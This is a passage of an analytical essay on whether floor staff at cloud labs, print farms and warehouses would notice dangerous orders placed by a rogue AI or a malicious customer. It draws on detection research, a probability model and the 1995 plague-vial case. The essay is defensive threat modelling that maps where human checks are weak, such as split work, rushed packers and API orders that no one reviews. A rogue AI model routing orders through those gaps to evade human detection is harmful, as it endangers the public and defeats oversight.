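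The total is rising quickly. In July 2026 the US National Science Foundation gave Penn State $20 million to lead one of 20 teams that will each develop a cloud lab over four years as part of a national network. Boston University (2026) announced an award of the same size. Georgia Tech launched a cloud lab in August.

These labs may restrict who can use them. Carnegie Mellon's lab was to serve only the university's own community, according to Technology Networks' *Building the World’s First University Cloud Lab*. A university already knows its students and staff, which makes it harder for an unknown customer to get in. But 95.5 WSB's *Georgia Tech launches new cloud lab aimed at speeding up research* (2026) reports that researchers there will no longer have to spend weeks on site learning to use the equipment. During those weeks, other people in the lab would have got to know them and their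 project.

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London, doubted in 2022 that commercial labs would stay selective. She observed that they said they worked only with trusted partners but were "very keen to open their market." The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had already reported in 2019 that Transcriptic and another company, Synthace, served mostly large drug companies but claimed to be moving toward smaller users. An average experiment at Emerald cost only $25 at the time. Emerald's annual contract keeps small customers out, and the company could change its terms much faster than it could build new robots.

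Ginkgo already publishes a price of $39 a sample for its protein test and a guide for AI agents that place orders. The essay is probably right that a customer with an unusual protocol still has to work closely with Ginkgo's staff. A customer who wants a standard test seems to need much less conversation with them, although standard tests are also much more limited.

### The sales desk or the floor

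When a lab like Emerald takes on an unusual experiment, the sales staff and the engineers who adapt the protocol are the most likely to detect a problem. Floor staff join later, know less, and work from instructions that someone else appears to have approved. They act as a check mainly because the lab depends on them to restock reagents, which would otherwise soon run out.

Sales staff who ask about intended use may be screening the order or only working out a price. The customer hears the same question either way, but someone working out a price has less reason to doubt the answer and may not want to lose a $250,000 contract.

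Another problem with the sales desk is that its staff ask most of their questions before the first experiment, and the contract may then run for a year or more. Operators are present for every order, including any unrelated to what the customer originally described, but they probably never heard that description. Emerald's engineers are the most likely to know both the customer's code and what is happening on the lab floor. They would be a much better check if they reviewed a sample of ordinary orders as well as the ones that fail.

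Having more human staff does not necessarily make a lab safer. The Effective Altruism Forum essay expresses more concern about contract research organizations than about cloud labs, even though people do nearly all the work at the former. Skilled staff can carry out one-off procedures that robots can't, so they expand what a dangerous customer can do as well as making detection more likely.

Moving work to a cloud lab can reduce the number of people who understand it, even before robots replace any operators. Emerald Cloud Lab's *The Fastest & Most Cost Effective Way for Startups* compares a startup that has its own lab with one that uses Emerald. Both have two founders and two scientists, but the first also employs four technicians. Those technicians would have worked alongside the founders and known what the company was trying to make. Emerald's operators take over some of their work but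 learn much less about it.

If Emerald replaced its remaining operators with robots but kept its long discussions with new customers, it would depend much less on human labor and would probably be only slightly less likely to detect a rogue AI. Detection would fall much more at a lab that kept all its operators but let customers order unusual experiments without speaking to anyone, even though the lab floor would look the same.

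## What people still do in print farms and warehouses

A cloud lab's engineers talk to customers because they have to adapt unusual experiments to the machines. Print farms and warehouses have much less reason to talk to their customers. The file for a plastic part describes its whole shape, and a warehouse needs only a product code and an address. People still handle most orders at both, but they usually see the object without being told what it is for.

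### From the file to the finished part

In 2026, software commonly prices a part, runs basic checks on its file and converts the file for the printer. People still commonly review the file, clear the printer, and clean, inspect and pack the part.

To order a bracket from the online print service JLC3DP, a customer opens an account, uploads a file and picks a material. Software quotes a price and checks the bracket's dimensions, weight and wall thickness. Nobody at the company needs to have seen the design by this point.

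According to JLC3DP's *How to place a 3D printing order*, customers can't pay for a submitted order until engineers have looked for printing problems that the software missed. The engineers usually finish within four to six business hours. Staff at i-solids, another print service, also look at every file before the company takes any money, according to its *3D Printing Order Workflow & Frequently Asked Questions*. Shapeways, a third service, runs software checks at upload and a manual review after the customer orders.

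At i-solids and JLC3DP these reviewers are human approvers, because the job can't start without their consent.

However, they use this power only to decide whether the machines can make the part. i-solids warns customers that its staff "may not be familiar with the design or application" and don't check whether a part will fit or work. At Shapeways, a reviewer who rejects a model emails the customer a reason, a suggested fix and a screenshot of the problem. According to Shapeways' *Understanding Rejections in 3D Printing*, the customer can then correct the model, cancel it, or choose "Print It Anyway" and give up the right to a refund. This is sensible if the worst outcome is a broken ornament, but it lets the customer overrule the reviewer.

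Some customers have longer conversations with staff. i-solids sells engineering and design help by the hour, and an engineer who helps design a bracket will probably learn what it has to hold up. Shapeways' *Are you getting an error message when you upload your model?* describes engineers who work with customers to prepare a product for commercial production, in large volumes if necessary. A customer who has a good file and wants only a few copies can skip these conversations. A reviewer may not even glance at an order that reaches Slant 3D through its API.

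Once the bracket is printed, somebody usually has to take it off the printer. Slant 3D's machines eject their own parts, but this is unusual. 3DPrint.com's *2026: The Year of the Low Cost Print Farm* found very little automation at farms with desktop printers. Almost none have robot arms to change the print beds, and they grow mostly by hiring more people. One farm with 178 printers seems to have a single owner and no staff, while others employ 200 people. The article suggests that farms that don't automate survive more often, though it gives no figures.

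One person needs a lot of time to clear 100 printers and start the next batch, according to 3D Printing Journal's *The automation of AM production will advance only through desktop 3D printers*. Companies have tried robot arms and devices that swap the print beds. More flexible robots are still at the research stage. In *ChunkVLA-AM*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to pick up an object named in a written instruction and put it down elsewhere. The arm succeeded in 39 of 42 trials and toppled the object in the other three. The objects were red and blue blocks standing in for printed parts, which come in many more shapes.

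The amount of cleaning depends on the printer. Gabe Bentz of Slant 3D told Hanna that a well-designed part made from melted plastic can go straight from the machine into a box. Other printers harden a liquid resin or fuse a powder, and a person or machine has to remove the leftover material. Many parts also have supports, temporary structures that hold up overhanging sections during printing. Steiner (2026), in *What Will Change for Post-Processing in 2026?*, reports on a survey in which 59 percent of respondents removed supports and 53 percent said finishing took too long. PostProcess Technologies, which ran the survey, sells machines that do this work, so it had an interest in the second answer. But Stevenson (2026), in *HeyGears Looking at Automated Resin 3D Printing Production*, also describes a huge amount of manual work after resin printing.

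Some services have already bought such machines. Stratasys, a printer manufacturer that also sells parts, replaced manual resin removal with a machine at its plant in Tucson, Arizona. At PartsToGo, one of its customers, a machine removes and sieves the powder from a whole batch in about 20 minutes, which lets a small team run several printers, according to Stratasys. People may still have to load and unload the machines by hand. A salesman quoted in 3DPrint.com's *Post-Printing at RAPID 2026* said customers do this with his company's polishing machine, but in between can "push the button, and walk away."

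A worker who sorts printed parts may learn more about an order than one who cleans them. An industrial printer can make hundreds of different parts in one run, and someone then has to identify each one and match it to an order. IO+'s *3iD automates the bottleneck after 3D printing* (2026) calls this step surprisingly manual at many companies. The sorter sees every shape and may see which other parts the same customer wanted. 3iD, a Belgian print service, is introducing a line that separates the parts, recognizes them with cameras and sends each to the right order. The company expects to keep its employees for engineering, quality control and other skilled work. These employees may spot a bad surface more reliably than the sorters did, but know less about what else was in the order.

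### What an inspector looks for

An inspector compares a part with its drawing or specification. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quality Control Inspectors* lists the usual duties as reading blueprints, measuring products, accepting or rejecting them, and telling supervisors about defects. Most inspectors need only a high school diploma and up to a year of on-the-job training. The United States had 598,000 inspectors in 2024, mostly in manufacturing, but few are likely to have worked in print farms, where staff often just check parts by eye.

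i-solids publishes its tolerances, so we can see what its inspectors would do with the 200-millimeter bracket. For parts made from melted plastic, the overall dimensions may be off by 0.5 percent, or by half a millimeter if that is more. The bracket passes if it is between 199 and 201 millimeters long and its other dimensions, surface and strength are also acceptable. None of these measurements depends on whether the bracket will hold up a bookshelf or form part of a weapon. An inspector who does the job perfectly will reject a harmless bracket that is 2 millimeters short and pass a dangerous one that is exactly right.

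Good inspection helps a dangerous customer by making the part more likely to work. So print farms can't become safer in this respect just by hiring more inspectors, and would need inspectors to check for something other than quality.

An inspector may still recognize some objects without being asked to. Anybody who handles a cookie cutter, for example, knows roughly what the customer will do with it. But Slant 3D's industrial customers mostly order things like wheels, brackets and gears. A gear might go into a toy or a machine tool, and the inspector has a drawing of the gear but probably not of the product it goes into. An engineer with 30 years' experience would not do much better, because the part alone doesn't show what it is for. A part with no obvious purpose isn't suspicious either, because most manufacturers buy components and assemble them somewhere else.

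Recognizable objects can also mislead people. Airsoft guns, which fire plastic pellets, look like real weapons. In i.materialise's *Question regarding unclear content policy*, an employee of the print service told a customer that staff read the remarks on such orders and would ask for written proof if they had doubts. The part's shape gave them a reason to ask about its purpose, which a gear's would not have done. According to FacFox's *Legal explanation of our policy to prohibit orders of weapon*, that company may catch a banned part when it confirms the order or during a security check before dispatch. If it finds one at dispatch, it closes the order, destroys the part and keeps the money.

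Both policies are for screening orders, but FacFox evidently expects that someone in the dispatch room may recognize a part that nobody recognized on a screen. They have to do so before the carrier comes. At i-solids, FedEx collects parcels at around 6 p.m., Monday to Friday.

### Large farms and small shops

In a small print shop, one person may do all these jobs. Han Huang of the printer manufacturer Bambu Lab thinks that from about five machines onward "the bottleneck is your hands, not the printer," referring to finishing, packing and customer service (John, 2026, *A teenager's 160-printer warehouse shows how 3D printing outgrew the hobby shop*). An owner who answers a customer's email, trims the part and writes the address on the box has dealt with both the item and the customer, and will probably remember if the same person ordered something odd last month.

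A farm with 200 employees is likely to divide this work among people who each see only some of it. As a result, it may be worse than the small shop at detecting a strange order, even though it depends on human labor at least as much. I wouldn't rely too much on the small shop either, because its owner has little time for each part and needs the money. The owner of the farm with 178 printers looks so tired in some online videos that 3DPrint.com thinks the videos might put people off the business.

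Many farms also don't accept other people's designs. The 160 printers in John's article, in a warehouse in Clifton Park, New York, make can coolers designed by the business's owner. Wigglitz uses 3,100 printers to make children's toys. Staff at these farms clear plates and pack boxes as they would at a service like Slant 3D, but a rogue AI couldn't send the farms a file to print. As with cloud labs, the number of facilities that make things to a stranger's specifications is much smaller than the total.

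### An item's route through a warehouse

At a fulfillment service, a rogue AI could in principle be either the merchant or the shopper. Amazon's *Multi-Channel Fulfillment Program Policy* (2024) covers orders from all of a merchant's online sales channels, so the shopper may never have dealt with Amazon. The people who handle the goods usually don't deal with the merchant or the shopper.

About 1.84 million people worked in American warehousing and storage in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Warehousing and Storage*, although this includes cold stores and other warehouses that don't ship to shoppers. The Bureau's *Hand Laborers and Material Movers* counts 555,500 hand packers across all industries in 2025, including people who bag groceries. Hand packers need at most a month of training. Their official duties include inspecting items for defects but don't include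 asking who the items are for.

Amazon has published a photo tour of its warehouse in San Marcos, Texas, written by a manager who trains its staff. Workers in the receiving area unload products from manufacturers and sellers and put them into yellow trays called totes. HeiChat's *How Amazon Receives Your Inventory Efficiently and Accurately*, a summary for sellers, adds that they check each unit for damage. A unit with no scannable barcode, or with more than one, goes to an employee known as a problem solver.

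Receiving is a good time to raise an objection because the goods may sit on a shelf for weeks before anyone buys them. A supervisor could look into a strange product without stopping a truck. But no one has ordered the product yet, so the worker can judge only the product and perhaps the merchant's name on the carton.

Other workers then put each item into a numbered bin on a tall shelf unit. When a shopper orders it, a robot brings the unit to a picker, and a light points to the right item. The picker checks it for damage, puts it in a tote and sends the full tote to the packing area on a conveyor belt. At AMZ Prep, an independent fulfillment service, software sends each order to the pickers within seconds, and warehouse staff pick and pack it.

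In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) studied how Amazon's workers experience this system. Cheon read three of the workers' online communities, mostly between 2020 and 2022, and interviewed 16 people who had worked as packers, pickers or stowers (the workers who fill the shelves) at 16 warehouses. New pickers had to handle more than 200 items an hour, and at peak times the target could be 420. A picker has 18 seconds for each item at 200 an hour and less than 9 at 420, including the time to reach for it.

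Workers get their instructions from scanners that also record how long they take between items, and those who are too slow can lose their jobs. The interviews might exaggerate how rushed a typical worker feels, because people who join an online community to discuss speed targets may be the ones who struggle with them. That bias is less likely to explain the targets themselves. The system can't distinguish a packer who stops to wonder about a parcel from one who is simply slow.

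At the packing station, the packer scans the item and a screen suggests a box. The packer builds the box, puts the item in, tapes it shut and adds a barcode. AllAboutLean, a website on efficient manufacturing, explains in its account of Amazon's warehouses that people can't read the address from this barcode. The box then travels to a machine that weighs it, prints the address label and blows the label onto the top.

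No one worker at Amazon normally sees both a product and the address it is going to, because packers see only the product and the people who load the truck see only the address. At a smaller warehouse, where staff stick on the address labels themselves, a packer would know at least the shopper's name and address, but not what else the shopper had bought unless they happened to remember.

At Amazon's scale, remembering past orders would hardly ever help a packer. AllAboutLean reports that one warehouse shipped 900,000 to a million items a week, and that a warehouse easily has 100 packing stations. If 100 packers are on shift and software spreads the work evenly, the person who packed a shopper's first order has about a one in a hundred chance of packing the second. The true chance is lower, because the two orders may go through different warehouses or shifts.

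### When something goes wrong

Workers look at an item more carefully when it is damaged, has lost its label or doesn't match its record. The machine that adds the address also compares each box's weight with its expected weight, and staff check any discrepancy by hand. Pickers and packers pass damaged goods to the problem solvers.

Problem solvers probably get the best look at an item of anyone in the building. They can examine it more slowly than a packer can, and they may have to find out what it is. They may also know the other jobs well. Of Cheon and Erickson's 16 interviewees, 11 had held more than one role, and some had been both packers and problem solvers. But like the engineers who fix failed experiments at Emerald, problem solvers see only the orders that go wrong, and their task is to get the goods moving again, for example by replacing a torn label on a bottle.

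Amazon's staff inspect returned goods, restock the sellable ones and dispose of the rest, according to Stallion Express, a shipping company. They might notice that a shopper had used a product strangely, but too late to prevent it. A shopper who wanted a product for something dangerous is also not very likely to ask for a refund.

### What each worker can stop

Inspectors and packers have authority mostly over individual items rather than whole orders. If an inspector rejects a bracket because it is too short, the print farm will normally print another. If a packer sets aside a cracked bottle, the warehouse can send an undamaged one from the same shelf. Cloud labs do something similar when they repeat a failed experiment. In each case the customer still gets what they ordered, perhaps a day later.

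To stop the order itself, the worker would have to persuade someone else that the customer is the problem. Inspectors already report defects to a supervisor and packers already pass goods to a problem solver, so both know whom to tell, but neither has a standard form for reporting an item that looks fine but makes them uneasy.

The table compares workers at large companies, where staff divide the work. The owner of a small print shop would see more in every column.

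| Worker | The item | The pattern | The customer | What they may stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud lab technician | Containers, the names of some reagents and the next instruction | The plates on their own shift, often without knowing which belong together | Usually nothing | A step that looks unsafe or faulty, probably after asking an engineer |
| Part inspector | The finished part and its drawing or dimensions | Other copies in the batch, and perhaps other parts of the same order | At most a name on the paperwork | A part that doesn't match its specification, which the farm then usually prints again |
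| Warehouse packer | The product, often in its retail packaging | The contents of one box | Nothing at Amazon, or a name and address where packers add the labels | A damaged or mislabeled item, which the warehouse can usually replace |

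## How likely a worker is to notice a dangerous order

Nobody seems to have sent planted orders through a cloud lab, print farm or warehouse and counted how many the floor staff noticed. The best evidence comes from psychological studies of similar situations, in which people search for something rare, do one job while something unexpected appears, or work with software that is nearly always right. Judging by these results, a worker who isn't looking for dangerous orders will usually miss one, even when it is in plain view.

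### Searching for rare targets

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search for targets in images somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 image in 100 did, according to Fleck and Mitroff (2007) in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people who keep answering "nothing there" give up each search a little sooner, and so miss a target when one appears.

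Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar experiment in which 20 young adults looked for tools among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Ten of them missed 10 percent of the tools when half the images had one, 19 percent when a tenth did, and 31 percent when 2 percent did. The other ten could press a key to reverse their last answer, and they missed 4, 10 and 10 percent in the same three conditions. So people had often recognized the tool, but too late to stop themselves from pressing the wrong key.

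These volunteers spent less than three seconds on the average image. A technician preparing reagents has much longer with each bottle and can go back to it, so this kind of slip shouldn't matter much in a lab. It could matter more for an Amazon packer, whose boxes leave on a conveyor belt soon after they are taped.

The effect also occurs among experts doing their real jobs. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1 percent of the mammograms in the clinic showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session and missed 12 percent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The radiologists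 knew that the second session was an experiment, which complicates the comparison, but if anything they should have tried harder in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

Dangerous orders are presumably much rarer than 1 in 100. Mitroff and Biggs studied rarer targets in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, using millions of searches from a smartphone game called Airport Scanner. Players searched for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared in less than 0.15 percent of searches. They spotted these rare items 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared in more than 1 percent of searches, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Part of the difference may be that players hardly knew what the rarest items looked like, and a packer would have the same problem.

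*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that even novices did not miss lesions more often when they were rare, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. A worker might therefore notice an obviously wrong order, however rare such orders are.

Where the low prevalence effect does occur, it is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but this also led to more false alarms. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) offers motivation as another partial remedy. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout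 and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering, which suggests that a packer may struggle to stay alert through a ten-hour shift.

The volunteers, players and radiologists in these studies knew what they were looking for and had no other task, whereas a packer is busy filling boxes. Their detection rates are therefore probably closer to an upper limit for packers than to an estimate. Drivers are a better comparison because they watch for hazards while doing something else. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that drivers, too, notice hazards less often when hazards are rare.

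### Unexpected objects

People can also miss something fully visible because their attention is on another task, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) describes a study in which Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for small lumps called nodules in lung scans. In the last scan, they had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 didn't notice it, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

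Expertise seems to help people very little in noticing things they aren't looking for. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, combined 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found that 62 percent of novices and 56 percent of experts missed the unexpected object. The studies were small, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a fingerprint. They think the analysts had learned to filter out whatever didn't help them match prints.

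So the scientists whom Emerald replaced with former Amazon workers may have known more toxins by name, but they may have been no more likely to notice an odd name that had nothing to do with the step they were doing.

However, a gorilla is irrelevant to finding nodules, whereas a worker often has to attend to the very thing that is wrong with an order. Someone preparing reagents, for example, must read the names on the bottles to pick the right one. A suspicious ingredient is therefore more like what radiologists call an incidental finding, which is outside the purpose of the search but may still matter to the searcher. In the experiments in *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms*, people were more likely to miss targets when searching for a broad category than for a specific target. "Anything dangerous" is a very broad category, and the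 technician hasn't been asked to search for it.

The radiologists would all have recognized a gorilla if they had noticed it, but a dangerous order may have nothing visibly wrong with it. So for many orders, lack of knowledge will be a bigger obstacle to workers spotting the danger than lack of attention.

### Trusting the software

By the time an order reaches the floor, software has accepted it and turned it into instructions on a screen. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on how people work with automated systems and decision-support software, and describes two related problems. Complacency means watching the automation too little, and it arises when other tasks compete for people's attention. Automation bias means relying too much on imperfect advice, either by following a wrong recommendation or by missing a problem because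 the software gave no warning.

Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. They also concluded that automation bias can affect teams, so a company can't assume that a second technician will correct the first one's misplaced trust.

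Reliable software may make people less watchful. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) cites research in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems. In one study it describes, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the whole task by hand.

Most of these experiments studied people who were supposed to monitor a machine, whereas an operator at Emerald is supposed to follow a machine's instructions and so has even less reason to question them. Operators may also misunderstand what the software has approved. For example, a technician who sees that a design has passed Ginkgo's checks might assume that somebody has also considered its purpose.

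### Airport screeners

Undercover tests at airports measure how well people detect banned items when that is their job. In 2015, teams from the US Department of Homeland Security got such items past screeners in 67 of 70 tests, according to Fortune (2015). WTVR's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015) reports that the tests covered dozens of airports and that government officials confirmed the result. In another round two years later, the failure rate was around 80 percent, according to a source cited by Fortune (2017).

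It is hard to say how much of this was inattention. The department's inspector general told the Senate that the official results were secret, and blamed both technology failures and human error (Roth 2016, *Frustrated Travelers*). The testers also knew the system and were trying to beat it.

Screeners at one European airport did much better. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1,184 covert tests over four years in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners found the item in 79 percent of the tests. They did much worse on difficult tests, so differences in difficulty may partly explain the gap with the American results.

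The European screeners also had a lot of practice. Software projected pictures of weapons and bombs into 2.9 percent of the X-ray images of passengers' bags, recorded whether the screener noticed, and gave immediate feedback when they pressed the button. The 728 screeners saw about 1.2 million of these false threats. Similar practice worked in the laboratory, where frequent targets and feedback made people better at finding rare ones. A packer, by contrast, may work for ten years without seeing a known example of a dangerous order.

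A fast pace makes detection harder. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, let 22 baggage screeners work for up to an hour without a break and found that their detection rate stayed stable except when they had many bags to inspect. They also cite a study by Meuter and Lacherez in which screeners who inspected more than 5.4 images a minute found 94 percent of the projected threats at first, but 87 percent after half an hour.

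European rules make screeners take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes. Amazon's peak target for pickers works out at 7 items a minute, and they work for much longer than 20 minutes at a stretch.

### One worker and several

The four conditions for an unwitting check give a simple formula for the chance that one worker stops a dangerous order:

p = see × recognize × report × stop in time

Each term is the probability of a step, given that the earlier steps have happened. For example, "recognize" is the chance that a worker who has seen something informative realizes that something is wrong.

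As an invented example, suppose a worker has a 50 percent chance of seeing something informative, a 10 percent chance of recognizing the problem, a 50 percent chance of reporting it, and a 60 percent chance that the report stops the order in time. Then p = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.015, so the worker stops 1.5 percent of dangerous orders.

If several workers handle the order, the chance that at least one of them stops it is

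1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the chance for worker i, and ∏ means multiplying together the chances that each worker fails. Three workers like the one above give 1 − 0.985³, or about 4.4 percent. Even with three people handling it, more than 95 percent of dangerous orders would get through.

These numbers could be wrong by a lot in either direction. The 10 percent for recognition may be reasonable, since players of the airport game found the rarest items only 27 percent of the time, even though they were looking for them. An engineer who spends a week adapting a client's protocol should do much better than a packer. If we invent chances for the engineer too, say 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 for the four steps, the overall chance is about 24 percent. About 18 of the workers in the first example would together have the same chance.

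In this example, better recognition would help most. If every worker reported every problem they recognized, each would stop 3 percent of dangerous orders instead of 1.5. If they instead recognized every dangerous order they saw something informative about, each would stop 15 percent.

The formula for several workers assumes that they are independent, meaning that one worker's failure does not change the chance that the next will fail. Workers in the same building are unlikely to be independent, because they read the same labels, trust the same software and have often had the same training. Each may also assume that somebody else would have objected.

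If one dangerous order in ten looks wrong to everyone who sees something informative about it, and the other nine look fine to everybody, each worker in the invented example still stops 1.5 percent of dangerous orders. Three of them together stop about 3.9 percent, slightly below the 4.4 percent that three independent workers would stop. The gap becomes large with more workers. Forty-six independent workers would stop about half of the dangerous orders, but workers with the same blind spot could never stop more than a tenth, however many there were. A company that wants better detection should therefore prefer people who know different things to more people who know the same things.

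All of this is the chance for a single order, and a customer who needs many orders gives the staff more opportunities.

### Why most alarms would be false

Staff who notice more dangerous orders will probably also suspect more harmless ones. Suppose that 1 order in 100,000 is dangerous, and that staff flag 50 percent of dangerous orders (the hit rate) and 1 percent of harmless ones (the false alarm rate). These numbers are invented too, and nobody knows how common dangerous orders really are. Out of 200,000 orders, staff would flag one of the two dangerous ones and about 2,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 flag in 2,000 would be correct.

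The table shows how this changes with other assumptions.

| Dangerous orders | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 1% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 1% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 1% | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 0.06% | About 1 in 120 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1% | About 1 in 21 |

Even if staff caught every dangerous order, 999 of every 1,000 orders they flagged would be harmless. The 5 percent chance of catching a dangerous order matches the earlier example, in which a worker has a 50 percent chance of seeing something informative and a 10 percent chance of recognizing it if they see it.

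Fewer false alarms would help much more. When tools were rare in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, volunteers who couldn't correct their answers reported a tool that wasn't there in only 0.06 percent of images. But tools such as hammers are easy to recognize. Mammograms are more ambiguous, and the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues wrongly flagged 20 percent of the planted healthy cases in the clinic. Most strange orders are probably ambiguous too, because honest scientists and designers often order strange things.

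The last row of the table assumes that staff focus on a group of orders in which dangerous ones are a hundred times more common, such as those with certain ingredients. Choosing that group and telling staff about it would be order screening.

### What false alarms do to the people who raise them

Suppose a packer handles 200 orders an hour for eight hours, or 1,600 a day. If the packer wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless orders, that makes 16 false alarms a day, and it would take about 125 working days, or six months, to flag one dangerous order. The supervisor would have to check about 2,000 false alarms in that time, and would probably ask the packer to stop flagging orders long before the dangerous one arrived.

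Each flag also counts against the packer, because Amazon's scanners record the delay. Staying silent almost always does no harm, and when it does, the packer will probably never find out. Evans and colleagues point out that it is usually wise to be cautious about reporting very rare events, since somebody who thinks they have seen a flying saucer, for instance, is probably mistaken.

This caution reduces false alarms as well as correct detections. When cancer was rare, the radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers instead of 12, and they wrongly flagged 20 percent of the healthy cases instead of 27, though the difference in false alarms could have been chance. Packers who report only what seems blatantly wrong would likewise miss more dangerous orders but raise fewer false alarms, which their supervisors would probably welcome.

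Yet 2,000 false alarms might be worthwhile for everyone else. If each flag takes $20 of somebody's time to check, and the check is reliable, the company spends about $40,000 for each dangerous order it stops, which is very little if the order could have helped someone kill people. But the packer and the company bear the burden, while most of the benefit goes to strangers.

A cloud lab has fewer orders, so false alarms are less of a burden. With 1,000 orders a year and the same rates, staff would raise about ten flags annually. An engineer could investigate all ten, perhaps by reading the protocol or calling the customer. But a correct flag would come only about once every 200 years, so staff could not learn from experience how well they spot dangerous orders unless somebody planted test orders.

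### When several people share an order

Dividing an order among more people adds terms to the formula, but it also gives each person less information, and recognizing a dangerous order often depends on combining several pieces of information. A reagent may be ordinary for a university that studies nerve disease but odd for a customer who claims to make shampoo. If one person reads the bottle and another reads the customer's name, neither has a reason to report the order.

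Suppose one technician handles a whole order and has a 30 percent chance of recognizing a problem, with the other three chances the same as in the first example. The technician then stops 4.5 percent of dangerous orders. If three people divide the work and each has a 10 percent chance of recognizing a problem, together they stop 4.4 percent. But if each has only a 2 percent chance, because the clues make sense only together, they stop 0.9 percent. When the chances are this small, dividing the work among three people weakens the check unless each has at least about a third of the original chance of recognizing a problem.

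Some problems are visible in a single item, such as a toxin's name on a label. Dividing the work does little to hide these problems, and may help expose them if it brings in somebody who happens to know the name. It hampers detection most when the warning sign is a pattern or a mismatch between the customer and the order.

Workers could make up for this by talking to each other. A technician who mentions an odd reagent over lunch may learn that a colleague wondered about the same customer last week. An engineer who receives a report can look up the customer and the rest of the order. But someone has to speak up first, based on a fragment of the order that nearly always looks harmless.

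## Orders that staff caught and orders they let through

Workers sometimes speak up about dangerous orders, and a few real cases test the argument's third premise, that noticing such an order gets it stopped. None of these cases comes from a cloud lab, print farm or fulfillment service, and there seems to be no published case in which staff at one of these businesses stopped a dangerous order, or noticed one and let it through. Perhaps dangerous customers rarely use these businesses, staff rarely notice, or companies keep quiet when staff do notice.

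The closest cases involve a company that sells microbes, a freight terminal and a self-storage depot. The details that matter in each are who noticed, what gave the customer away, whether the goods had already left, and who had the power to stop them.

### Plague bacteria by mail

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who inspected wells and tanks for a laboratory company in Ohio, paid about $300 for three vials of the bacterium that causes plague. He bought them from the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) in Rockville, Maryland, which keeps microbes and supplies them to scientists.

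According to Pravecek's *Lest We Forget* (2011), Harris phoned on May 3 to set up an account and ordered the vials two days later, using his employer's credentials without permission. ATCC shipped them on May 9. On May 10 Harris grew impatient and phoned again to ask about them. The employee who took the call found his manner odd and alerted the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). When the CDC contacted Harris, he said he was preparing for an invasion of germ-carrying rats from Iraq. ATCC also told public health officials in Ohio, who called the police.

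On May 12, about 20 officers and firefighters raided Harris's house and found the vials in the glove compartment of his car, according to Carus's *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (1998).

Accounts differ about who at ATCC caught Harris. Pravecek credits a technician, while The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail* credits a telephone operator. The Washington Post's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case* reports that several workers grew suspicious after Harris pestered them. The case is probably the clearest known example of an unwitting check. The deliberate check had already failed, because ATCC had accepted Harris's credentials and filled the order before somebody noticed how he sounded on the phone.

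ATCC's staff had known for five days what Harris wanted and were not concerned, because selling dangerous microbes to laboratories was an ordinary part of their business. His behavior made them suspicious only because he called. Crenson and Mendoza (2002), writing for the Associated Press, thought he might have succeeded if he hadn't called.

The employee's report came a day too late to stop the vials from shipping. Crenson and Mendoza write that federal agents arrived the day after the vials did, which would put the delivery on about May 11. The vials were therefore probably still in transit when Harris phoned, but nobody intercepted them. The bacteria in them were freeze-dried, and the police recovered the vials before Harris had revived any. If a customer had ordered something ready to use, they would have had it for a day before agents arrived.

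The police had little power to act because no federal law at the time restricted who could possess plague bacteria. Prosecutors instead charged Harris with fraud for claiming that the vials were for his employer. He pleaded guilty to one count and received 18 months' probation. Pravecek also quotes an account in which a public health official struggled to convince a colleague that the call about the plague order wasn't a joke.

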